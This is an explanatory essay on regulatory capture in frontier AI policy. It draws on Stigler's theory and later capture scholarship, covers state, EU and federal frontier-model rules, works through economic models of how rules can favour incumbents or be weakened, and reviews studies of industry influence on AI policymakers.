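# Regulatory capture and frontier AI: industry influence on the rules, the comparison with aviation, and whether to regulate applications or models

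## What is regulatory capture, and which AI rules are at issue?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry acts to steer its own regulation, either the law or how it is applied, away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying American railroads, trucking, airlines and broadcasting. More recently, researchers, investors and politicians have applied it to artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies build the most capable models and know more about them than any government does. Critics use the term for two very different outcomes that would both benefit these companies. Some expect the companies to seek rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, while others expect them to weaken or block rules that would cost them money.

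### Stigler's argument

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George J. Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, and that the rules then operate mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, but later writers associated it with him.

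Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry could use its political influence to ask for cash, but cash would attract new firms, and the existing ones would have to share it. He argues that they therefore gain more from control over who may enter the market. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which raised what buyers paid for petroleum products by $5 billion a year or more. The industry would have found a direct payment of half that amount just as attractive, except that every new refiner could have claimed a share.

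A democracy can put up with this because each person loses little. Spread over the roughly 207 million Americans of 1971, $5 billion comes to about $24 each. Few people would study oil policy to save $24, while a refiner with millions at stake has good reason to hire lobbyists and support campaigns. Elections make the imbalance worse, because people vote rarely and on many issues at once. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries gains ten organised opponents and hardly any organised supporters. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler drew on Mancur Olson's work on collective action. In a group of five firms, each collects about a fifth of whatever the group wins, so one firm may pay for the lobbying even if the others do not. In a group of millions, each person's share is so small that they do better to let others pay.

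Stigler also tested the theory. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where the roads were better. Those three factors account for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, produced weaker evidence. More than half the coefficients were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust.

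Correlations of this kind identify who gained from a rule. Stigler went further and argued that we should infer a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, an edited volume that reopened the subject, quote the economist Roger Noll's reply that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Another essay in ProMarket, written for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses and cites its famous line about industry acquiring regulation as the main example. The point about organisation has held up better than the claim that industry usually wins. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies it to AI, arguing that badly designed technology rules concentrate their benefits on large incumbents and spread their costs thinly over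 everyone else. He concludes that courts should do most of the regulating by applying general law, and that legislatures should do very little.

### Kinds of capture

An industry can get rules that favor it with help from groups that support those rules for other reasons. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) draws on his work as a government economist reviewing proposed regulations. He had expected companies to welcome his efforts against costly rules, but some feared he would succeed. He named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws out of conviction, while bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to close. The Baptists supply a public reason for the law and the bootleggers profit from it, but the two groups need not meet or like each other. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*,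 Yandle called this a "perhaps novel but crude theory".

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" scheme to AI. Safety advocates, many of whom it accepts as sincere, are the Baptists. Large developers are the bootleggers, since compliance costs burden small firms more. R Street therefore prefers private governance by insurers and voluntary standards bodies, because it thinks competing rule-makers are harder to capture. That inference is shaky, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large companies founded the Partnership on AI, one of R Street's examples of self-governance. A mixed coalition also does not show whether a rule is good, just as knowing who lobbied for Sunday closing does not show whether it reduces drunkenness.

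Organisation also helps an industry that wants less regulation. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases where organised firms weaken rules, or their enforcement, below what the public interest or the legislature's intent would require. They point to two federal banking agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. In the 1990s and early 2000s, both ruled that federal law displaced state mortgage laws for the institutions they supervised, which lawyers call preemption. In the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to reduce regulation is "probably now considerably more common" than pressure to expand it. This is an informed estimate rather than a count, but it is plausible because nearly every firm in an industry gains from lower compliance costs, whereas an entry barrier helps some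 firms and hurts others, and the two groups then lobby against each other.

Information capture is a regulator's dependence on the firms it regulates for the facts and expertise it needs to judge them. AI regulators are vulnerable to it. In a policy brief for the Montreal research institute Mila, von Knebel cites budgets far below industry's research spending, difficulty hiring and keeping technical staff, and intellectual property rights that block access to proprietary information. An agency with these problems may have to ask a developer what its model can do, how to measure it and whether the results are worrying.

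Other writers use the same term differently. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) uses it to describe an excess of information, in which American agencies must consider every comment they receive and parties with money can bury them in technical material until poorer groups drop out. An agency can have this problem and still depend on firms for information, since receiving more material from them does not give it an independent way to check that material. Capture can also be cultural, in that officials may come to share the industry's assumptions because they admire its executives, know them personally or hope to join them. Dependence and shared assumptions can both arise without a threat, a bribe or a plan, so they are hard to fit into any strict definition of capture.

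### When does influence amount to capture?

Carpenter and Moss wrote their definition because they thought people diagnosed capture far too easily. To claim it, they argue, one must answer three questions:

1. What would the public interest require? The answer has to be specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong.
2. Did policy move away from that, and toward what the industry wanted?
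3. Did the industry intend the move, and act effectively enough to have caused an appreciable part of it?

An industry's motive does not prove that it captured its regulator. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it is evidence only of what Olney predicted.

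A firm's support for a rule does not by itself establish capture. In the 2000s the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied hard for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco, and in 2009 Congress gave the agency that power. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a contributor to the Carpenter and Moss volume, presents the episode as a public health agency overcoming a hostile industry. Wallach's review of the book, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, replies that one can easily tell the opposite story, in which the market leader wanted a regime inhospitable to upstart competitors. Even if that was the motive and the company stood to gain, establishing capture would require showing that the law was worse for the public than the one Congress would otherwise have passed, and that Philip Morris made the difference. Because a law can reduce smoking and also protect the leading brand, one would have to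 find the provisions that served the company at the public's expense and trace them to its lobbying. The same kind of evidence would be needed to show capture by an AI developer, whether it endorses a safety bill or opposes it.

An industry's silence about a rule is also weak evidence of capture. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the federal standard for cotton dust in factories once they had met it. He presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss answer that rules also survive because of inertia, the many veto points in American government, or public support.

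Wallach calls the definition "exceptionally demanding", and he has a point. Even those who proposed it cannot name one uncontested case. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline market until its abolition, comes closest, but that capture is hard to prove there too. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, and they consider over-diagnosis the more common error. Wallach also suspects a political purpose. Critics of regulation used the old theory to argue for deregulation in the 1970s, and he thinks the new one, with corrosive capture added, gives the same scientific authority to calls for more regulation.

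The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one might infer it from the statutes, so that capture occurs when special interests move policy away from what the legislature intended. This works reasonably well for an agency with an old and clear mandate, but much less well for AI, where legislatures are still writing the statutes and companies are lobbying over the text.

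Experts also disagree about whether capture requires intent. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture in AI policy as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Such outcomes can include weak rules and missing rules. The paper stresses that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable because regulators need the expertise. Its definition doesn't require intent. If a developer persuades an agency to rely on its safety tests and the tests turn out to be poor, this could be capture even if the developer believed they were adequate. Carpenter and Moss would consider it a mistake unless the developer knew the tests were inadequate.

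The remedy for capture depends on how strong it is. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the rule were abolished or replaced entirely. Some capture in an AI law would therefore not be a sufficient reason to repeal it. Where the capture is corrosive, meaning that industry has weakened the rule, repeal may even give industry more of what it wanted.

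### The AI rules

Most of the laws in dispute rely on the idea of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators cannot easily measure capability in advance, so they often use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which legal duties apply. The developer trains the model, and a deployer uses it in a product or service, called the application. If a software firm builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer, the firm is a deployer and the screening tool is the application. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it offers its own models through ChatGPT. The vocabulary varies from law to law. In California's statute, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party, which the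 developer ordinarily does.

The main rules stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model chapter | Developers that offer such models in the EU; extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Documentation and a copyright policy; above the threshold, also risk assessment, testing and incident reports | Duties apply since August 2025 |
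| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a public safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers; more duties above the same revenue line | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
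| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US federal framework | Nobody, formally | Early government access to top models | Voluntary; ordered June 2026 |

Whether the law should target applications, models or the companies behind them is disputed. The EU AI Act regulates both applications and models, with separate rules for high-risk applications such as hiring tools. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when a model's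 training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers above that line must also test their models adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. On the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert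 an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

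The developer decides most of what goes into the framework. The statute lists the topics, including how the developer incorporates national standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but leaves the risk thresholds and safeguards to the developer. This design raises concerns about information capture, because the state holds each developer to commitments that the developer drafted. SB 53 partly offsets this by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law also protects whistleblowers. Goodwin describes SB 53 as the milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

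New York's law ended up close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for a repeat (previously $30 million). California caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. The figures alone don't establish whether industry lobbying led to the cut, or whether the original fines served the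 public better.

Some differences remain. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and receive the developers' reports. The office can also write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. This lets New York tighten the law without returning to the legislature, but it also lets companies lobby the office, where fewer people are watching.

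Illinois went further when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, Morrison Foerster wrote that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An outside auditor could let the state rely less on the companies' own accounts, provided the auditor does not also depend on the companies.

None of these laws requires pre-deployment approval, in which an authority must permit a product before its release. The federal government does not formally require it either. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. In practice, however, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced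 models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as de facto licensing. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026), so outsiders could not compare its terms with what the companies had asked for.

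## How could rules for frontier models favour the companies they bind?

A rule that costs a company money can still raise its profits if it weakens the company's competitors enough. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), the standard account of this tactic, compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out a smaller one and hopes to earn the money back later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if the rivals stay in business, because they sell less, which lets the firm charge more or take some of their customers. For example, a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals and cost the leading firm almost nothing.

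The firm gains when the profit it keeps through weaker competition exceeds its own cost of compliance. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, put this as a condition on prices: the market price has to rise by more than the firm's average cost. If all suppliers respond to prices equally strongly, then for small changes

price increase = ΔMC / (1 + εD/εS)

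Here ΔMC is the rise in the cost of producing one more unit, averaged across suppliers by market share. The elasticities εD and εS measure how strongly buyers cut back and suppliers expand, respectively, when the price rises. Suppose a leader and its rivals each supply half the output, and both elasticities equal 1. If a rule adds $1 per unit to the leader's costs and $6 to the rivals', the average increase is $3.50, so the price rises by $1.75 and the leader earns 75 cents more per unit. If the rule adds only $2 to the rivals' costs, the price rises by 75 cents and the leader loses 25 cents per unit. If buyers can switch freely to a product the rule doesn't cover, the price can't rise.

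### Fixed compliance costs

Much of what the new AI laws require, such as a safety framework or a team to report incidents, costs about the same however many customers a developer has. These fixed costs do not make the next query more expensive to serve, so they do not raise prices directly. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, show that a firm can still profit from raising fixed costs for everyone, itself included, if this drives a rival out of the market or keeps a newcomer from entering.

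Suppose, for illustration, that three identical firms each earn $225 million a year before fixed costs of $150 million, leaving $75 million in profit. With only two firms in the market, each would earn $400 million before fixed costs. A rule that adds $75 million to each firm's costs reduces all three firms' profits to zero. If one then leaves the market, the other two each make $175 million in profit, more than twice what they made before the rule. If the rule adds only $50 million, all three stay and each makes $50 million less. A firm that wants protection from competition therefore needs a rule expensive enough to drive out a competitor, and must be confident that it won't have to leave itself.

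The next example, also illustrative, shows a compliance cost of $10 million a year as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for developers with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | No exemption | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0 |
| $400 million | 2.5% | 0 |
| Just above $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

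The exemption spares the start-up a cost that would put it in serious trouble but that the largest firm hardly notices. The heaviest burden, 2%, then falls on the challenger that has just crossed the line. At a profit margin of 10%, that challenger would need another $100 million in sales to earn as much profit as it did just below the line, so it has a reason to grow more slowly or sell itself to a larger company.

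American firms in general show a similar pattern. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang measured the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance work. The share is about 47% higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms, then falls at larger ones. Mid-sized firms also spend about 18% more on compliance per employee than large ones, according to Fortune (2024). It explains that many rules exempt small firms, while large firms can spread the cost of specialist staff. The data cover all kinds of regulation, so they are better evidence for how AI compliance costs might vary with firm size than for any particular figure.

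The exemption helps independent open-weight developers with little revenue. At least in California, those that belong to a large company don't benefit, because their affiliates' revenue counts. Smaller developers whose models exceed California's compute threshold also keep some duties, so complying would still cost them a little. Even so, a company that can pay for a training run above 10^26 operations can probably afford another $10 million a year, so paperwork on this scale is unlikely to drive anyone out of frontier development by itself.

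### Thresholds, licences and standards

A high compute threshold is a poor barrier to entry because it burdens the leading companies and exempts rivals that train with less compute. In Salop and colleagues' model, the price depends on the costs of the marginal suppliers, the ones only just worth buying from. If the law exempts those suppliers, the leaders can't raise prices to cover the cost of complying, so it comes out of their profits.

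The effect of a fixed computing threshold could change over time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), in which the policy researcher Dean Ball argues for a different system discussed later in this section, warns that such a threshold will come to cover a much wider range of models, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply. The leading companies would gain only if legislators left both the threshold and the duties unchanged as computing became cheaper. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer build a strong model with less computation and stay below the threshold. Ball notes that thresholds written before the arrival of reasoning models, which rely on heavy training after the initial run, would have missed some models that were plainly at the frontier. Developers of such models gain at the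 expense of the firms above the threshold.

A licence, or any other form of pre-deployment approval, is more likely to keep out new competitors. Companies with approved models can keep selling them while they wait for the next approval, whereas a start-up has nothing to sell. If it spends $5 million a month and approval takes six months, it has to raise $30 million more before its first sale. This protects the leaders only if approval is slow or hard to obtain, their existing models stay on the market, and customers can't turn to unlicensed or foreign ones. Delays would also hurt the leaders, because they release new models often. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes registration regimes for frontier models. Registration would be a weaker barrier than licensing as long as the authority had to accept every complete filing.

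A licensing authority might benefit groups threatened by AI rather than AI companies. Ball expects doctors, lawyers, teachers, media companies and others to lobby a central AI regulator for rules that slow the technology down, such as requiring a licensed professional to review a model's output. That would be special-interest regulation, but not capture by the regulated industry.

Technical standards favour companies that already meet them. Dickinson argues that large technology firms promote standards that mirror their own internal practices and present them as best practice, knowing that competitors with other designs or fewer resources will struggle to comply. In an earlier case, from household appliances, Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter American energy standards, which its rivals were less ready to meet. Such standards can also save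 electricity.

A standard can exclude AI companies only if it prescribes a method and is binding, or at least expected by courts and large customers. If it instead prescribes a result, such as a maximum rate at which a model helps with dangerous requests, a newcomer can reach that result in its own way. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* reports that industry players such as Scale AI set, or helped to set, numerous safety validation standards at the British and American AI safety institutes. This is evidence of industry access, but weaker evidence of a barrier, because most of the work was voluntary and Scale AI supplies data and testing to frontier developers but is not a leading developer itself.

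### Open-weight restrictions and liability shields

Developers who sell access to closed models stand to gain from restrictions on open weights, because anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model without paying its developer for each query. Such restrictions would hurt open-weight developers, the companies that host their models, and customers who use those models as a cheap alternative. In the price model, open-weight developers and hosts are often the marginal suppliers, so a rule that removes them is more likely to raise prices than one that adds paperwork for the leading companies.

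A rule can restrict open-weight models without mentioning them. Ball points out that an open-weight developer often can't monitor how people use its model, and can't guarantee that they will leave the safeguards in place. It therefore couldn't meet a duty to do either, though a closed developer could do so routinely. He argues that negligence law could have the same effect. Because a closed model can always have stronger safeguards, a court could always find that an open-weight developer might have done more, and hold it liable however careful it had been. The restriction would protect closed developers only if governments could enforce it against foreign models and copies already in circulation. If open weights do make a catastrophe more likely, the same rule could also serve the public. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk,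 but that this could change.

OpenAI has made at least one direct request of this type. In a March 2025 letter to the White House, which Dickinson cites, it described the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek as state-controlled and recommended that the government ban its models. Hviid and Olczak say domestic firms may have a strong advantage over foreign ones in lobbying. The letter fits that description, but it is equally consistent with a sincere security concern.

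The last mechanism is approval that shields a firm from lawsuits. Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to certify developers. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits in tort, the law of civil wrongs, when a user misuses its model to harm someone. It would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or harm from the developer's own use of its models. Ball's main argument is that other foundational technologies already have such protection, since the victims of a telephone fraud, for example, cannot sue the telephone company.

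Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits, and injured people would lose a possible source of compensation. Uncertified competitors could still be sued, and investors and customters might avoid them for that reason. The protection would therefore favour large firms if lawsuits are a serious risk and certification is much harder for small firms to obtain. If certification is easy, the protection weakens safety. Ball expects developers to look for the most lenient certifier, so he would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. He calls this a blunt instrument. The commission may be unwilling to use it, since it would punish companies that had done nothing wrong and all the affected developers would lobby against it.

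### Metcalf's argument that AI is prone to capture

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which he defines as the use of economic or political power to turn regulation into unjust enrichment. He concludes by calling for caution, since he accepts that researchers, politicians and the public support safety rules. Dickinson cites him for the claim that three features make AI and other high-technology industries especially susceptible to capture: rapid innovation, an information gap between companies and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

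The information gap is the strongest of the three, because a regulator that depends on firms for information will find it hard to notice when a proposed test suits the firm that proposed it. Competitors can notice and have good reason to complain, so the gap matters most where the leading firms want the same thing.

Concentration makes it easier for firms to organise, as Olson's theory predicts, but it doesn't give them a common interest in barriers to entry. Closed and open-weight developers, for example, want different rules. The R Street Institute reports that the lead at the frontier has alternated among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. It reasonably treats this competition as a motive for capture, but the competition also makes capture harder, because a firm that raises costs for whoever is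 behind may soon be behind itself. Rapid innovation also helps capture by leaving regulators out of date, but hinders it because a standard built around one company's current methods won't protect that company for long.

Ball objects that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors, though he adds that they have been good at exploiting existing rules. This record is only partly reassuring, because most of these companies grew up with few sector-specific rules that they could have turned into barriers. Metcalf's argument is still a reason to examine AI rules closely. It shows that companies have the opportunity to influence the rules, and all three features would help an industry weaken a rule just as much as they would help it write a protective one.

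### Gaining from weak rules

Corrosive capture is simpler economically, because companies can benefit without rivals leaving the market or prices rising. It harms the people who bear the risk of an accident or misuse. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about outcomes like this, where rules are missing or weak, and about rules that favour some policy goals over others.

Companies may save the most by avoiding delay. Suppose a company with $50 billion in revenue expects a new model to add $5 billion a year. A three-month wait for approval would cost it $1.25 billion in sales, or 125 times the $10 million it spends on compliance in the earlier example. The company could sincerely welcome reporting duties and still fight hard against an approval requirement. Its public support for "regulation" in general is therefore very weak evidence of whether it is lobbying for stricter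 or looser rules.

Companies have several routes to a weaker rule:

- They can ask for fewer duties, smaller penalties or a narrower definition of who is covered.
- They can ask for federal preemption of state law. This is corrosive if the federal rule is weaker or missing. If it is equally strong, preemption may simply spare firms the fixed cost of following many state laws, which helps small ones most.
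- They can ask for a later start date, which saves every firm a year of costs for each year of delay.
- They can offer a technical measure in place of a legal duty. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies' privacy tools, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques also work as means of legal influence.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the usual arguments for such requests: that compliance takes money from innovation, that it kills start-ups, and that slower progress harms national security. The argument about start-ups is correct when compliance has a fixed cost and there is no exemption, as the table shows, but it is a poor argument against a law that already exempts them.

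A weakened rule can be worse than none. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* models a general-purpose developer and a specialist who adapts its technology for a particular field. Weak regulation aimed mainly at the specialist can reduce investment in safety below the level without any regulation. This might happen because a developer that knows the specialist must meet a minimum standard can leave more of the safety work to it. Well-placed rules on both companies can benefit them both. The result is theoretical, but it means that a developer who moves legal duties onto its customers may do more damage than the remaining text of the law suggests.

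### Telling the two apart

The two kinds of capture leave different evidence.

| Evidence | Barrier against rivals | Corrosive capture |
|---|---|---|
| What the company requests | Licences, fewer exemptions, standards based on its own methods | Fewer duties, higher thresholds, smaller penalties, delay |
| Who agrees | Leaders in favour, challengers opposed | Most of the industry on one side |
| Effect on the market | Fewer new firms, higher prices | Little loss of competition |
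| Effect on safety | Little gain for the added cost | Less testing or more harm than under the stronger rule |

A company's private comments on draft text are better evidence of its motives than its public statements, and its position on exemptions is especially informative. A leading company that wants rules to keep competitors out can be expected to oppose an exemption for small developers, while one that only wants lighter duties has little reason to object. Opposition is not conclusive evidence, however, because a company that believes a small developer could cause a catastrophe would also oppose the exemption.

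Under a test from Salop and colleagues, a leading company did not seek a rule as a barrier if the rule could not plausibly raise both its rivals' costs and its own profits. Whether or not the test rules out that motive, it does not settle whether the rule serves the public. Accusations of capture are even weaker evidence. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an industry can itself complain of capture to block a rule it dislikes.

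Both kinds can also occur in the same law. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot initiative funded by a property developer. Dickinson says industry lobbyists helped to soften the definitions and add exceptions, while the fixed costs that remained were easier for large firms to bear. In its own assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of those costs. Dickinson acknowledges that the act expanded users' rights and does not allege bad faith, but he treats the episode as a reason for legislatures to do less. Only the burden on small firms could support that conclusion, and an exemption might have dealt with it. The remedy for the softened definitions would have been a stronger law.

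## What do studies of industry influence on AI policy show?

Researchers have good evidence that AI companies have and use a lot of access to policymakers, but much less evidence that this changed any rule. They have interviewed policy experts, coded news articles, counted the sources cited in public comments and analysed testimony to the US Senate. These methods can show who took part and what they argued. To establish capture, researchers would also have to estimate what the rule would have been without the industry's efforts, which is much harder.

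### Surveys of the channels

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

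| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately, testify at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
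| Media capture | Influence journalists and coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund campaigns, give gifts to officials | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall committees or delay enforcement | 1 |

The counts show how many experts thought a channel important, not how strongly it affects policy. The sample was small and not random, and a printed list may have prompted some of the answers. No rules for general-purpose AI were yet being enforced in the United States, Britain or the EU, which probably explains why few experts talked about enforcement.

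The preprint of the study sorts the outcomes of regulatory capture into three groups. The first concerns the content of a policy, which may be too weak, keep out competitors, or favour particular firms through technical standards. The second concerns enforcement, which may be absent or may spare certain companies. The third concerns the structure of government, for example when an agency has no money to enforce its rules or a poor federal law displaces state laws. Most experts worried about weak or missing rules. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those played it down. One said developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully, which is no longer true. The other said barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

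Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured, though many disliked how much influence industry had. They named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up nearly as often, so these experts would have had trouble agreeing on which outcomes were against the public interest.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to count instances of industry influence in news reports. They drew up a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They applied it to 100 articles. They chose 25 at random from a collection they and their colleagues had built up while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods between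 October 2023 and March 2025, around the international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

Two team members read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels on which they could not agree, which left 249 instances. Discussion is a normal way to settle such disagreements, but the initial agreement was so low that another team could easily have reached a different total.

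The largest categories were influence over knowledge and debate, and evasion of the law. Companies disregarded laws in 17% of the articles and interpreted them contentiously in 14%, mostly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. These cases probably don't belong in a count of capture. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking copyright law, and may get away with it because enforcement is weak, but that doesn't mean it has influenced the law or the people who enforce it.

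Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection and 3% of the Reuters articles, and movement between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. These gaps reflect how people choose articles more than how often companies lobby. Reporters can cover a lawsuit or a speech much more easily than a private meeting. The team's search also kept only headlines containing certain words, including "antitrust", "Musk" and "OpenAI", which probably brought in extra stories about legal disputes. The average Reuters article contained about two mechanisms in the first two periods and about three in early 2025, but this could reflect a change in coverage as well as in behaviour.

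Birhane and colleagues say their data cannot show whether any mechanism affected a regulatory outcome, but they still want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their count alone does not justify that, although their taxonomy is a useful list of things to investigate.

### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting happens before there is a bill to lobby on. Officials with little time have to decide which risks deserve attention and which remedies are realistic. A company can supply a description of the problem, a way to measure it and a ready-made remedy, such as its own safety policy. If officials start from these, the debate is about adjusting the company's proposal, and stronger options may never reach a draft. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought the period before drafting might be the most important, because it determines what the law will look like.

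In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this process in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She coded about 15 hours of testimony by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. She argues that these ideas made strict regulation seem harmful, futile or unpatriotic.

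Her best example is a claim about AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification. This fits her account of how a claim can become more certain as it passes from a company to a legislator.

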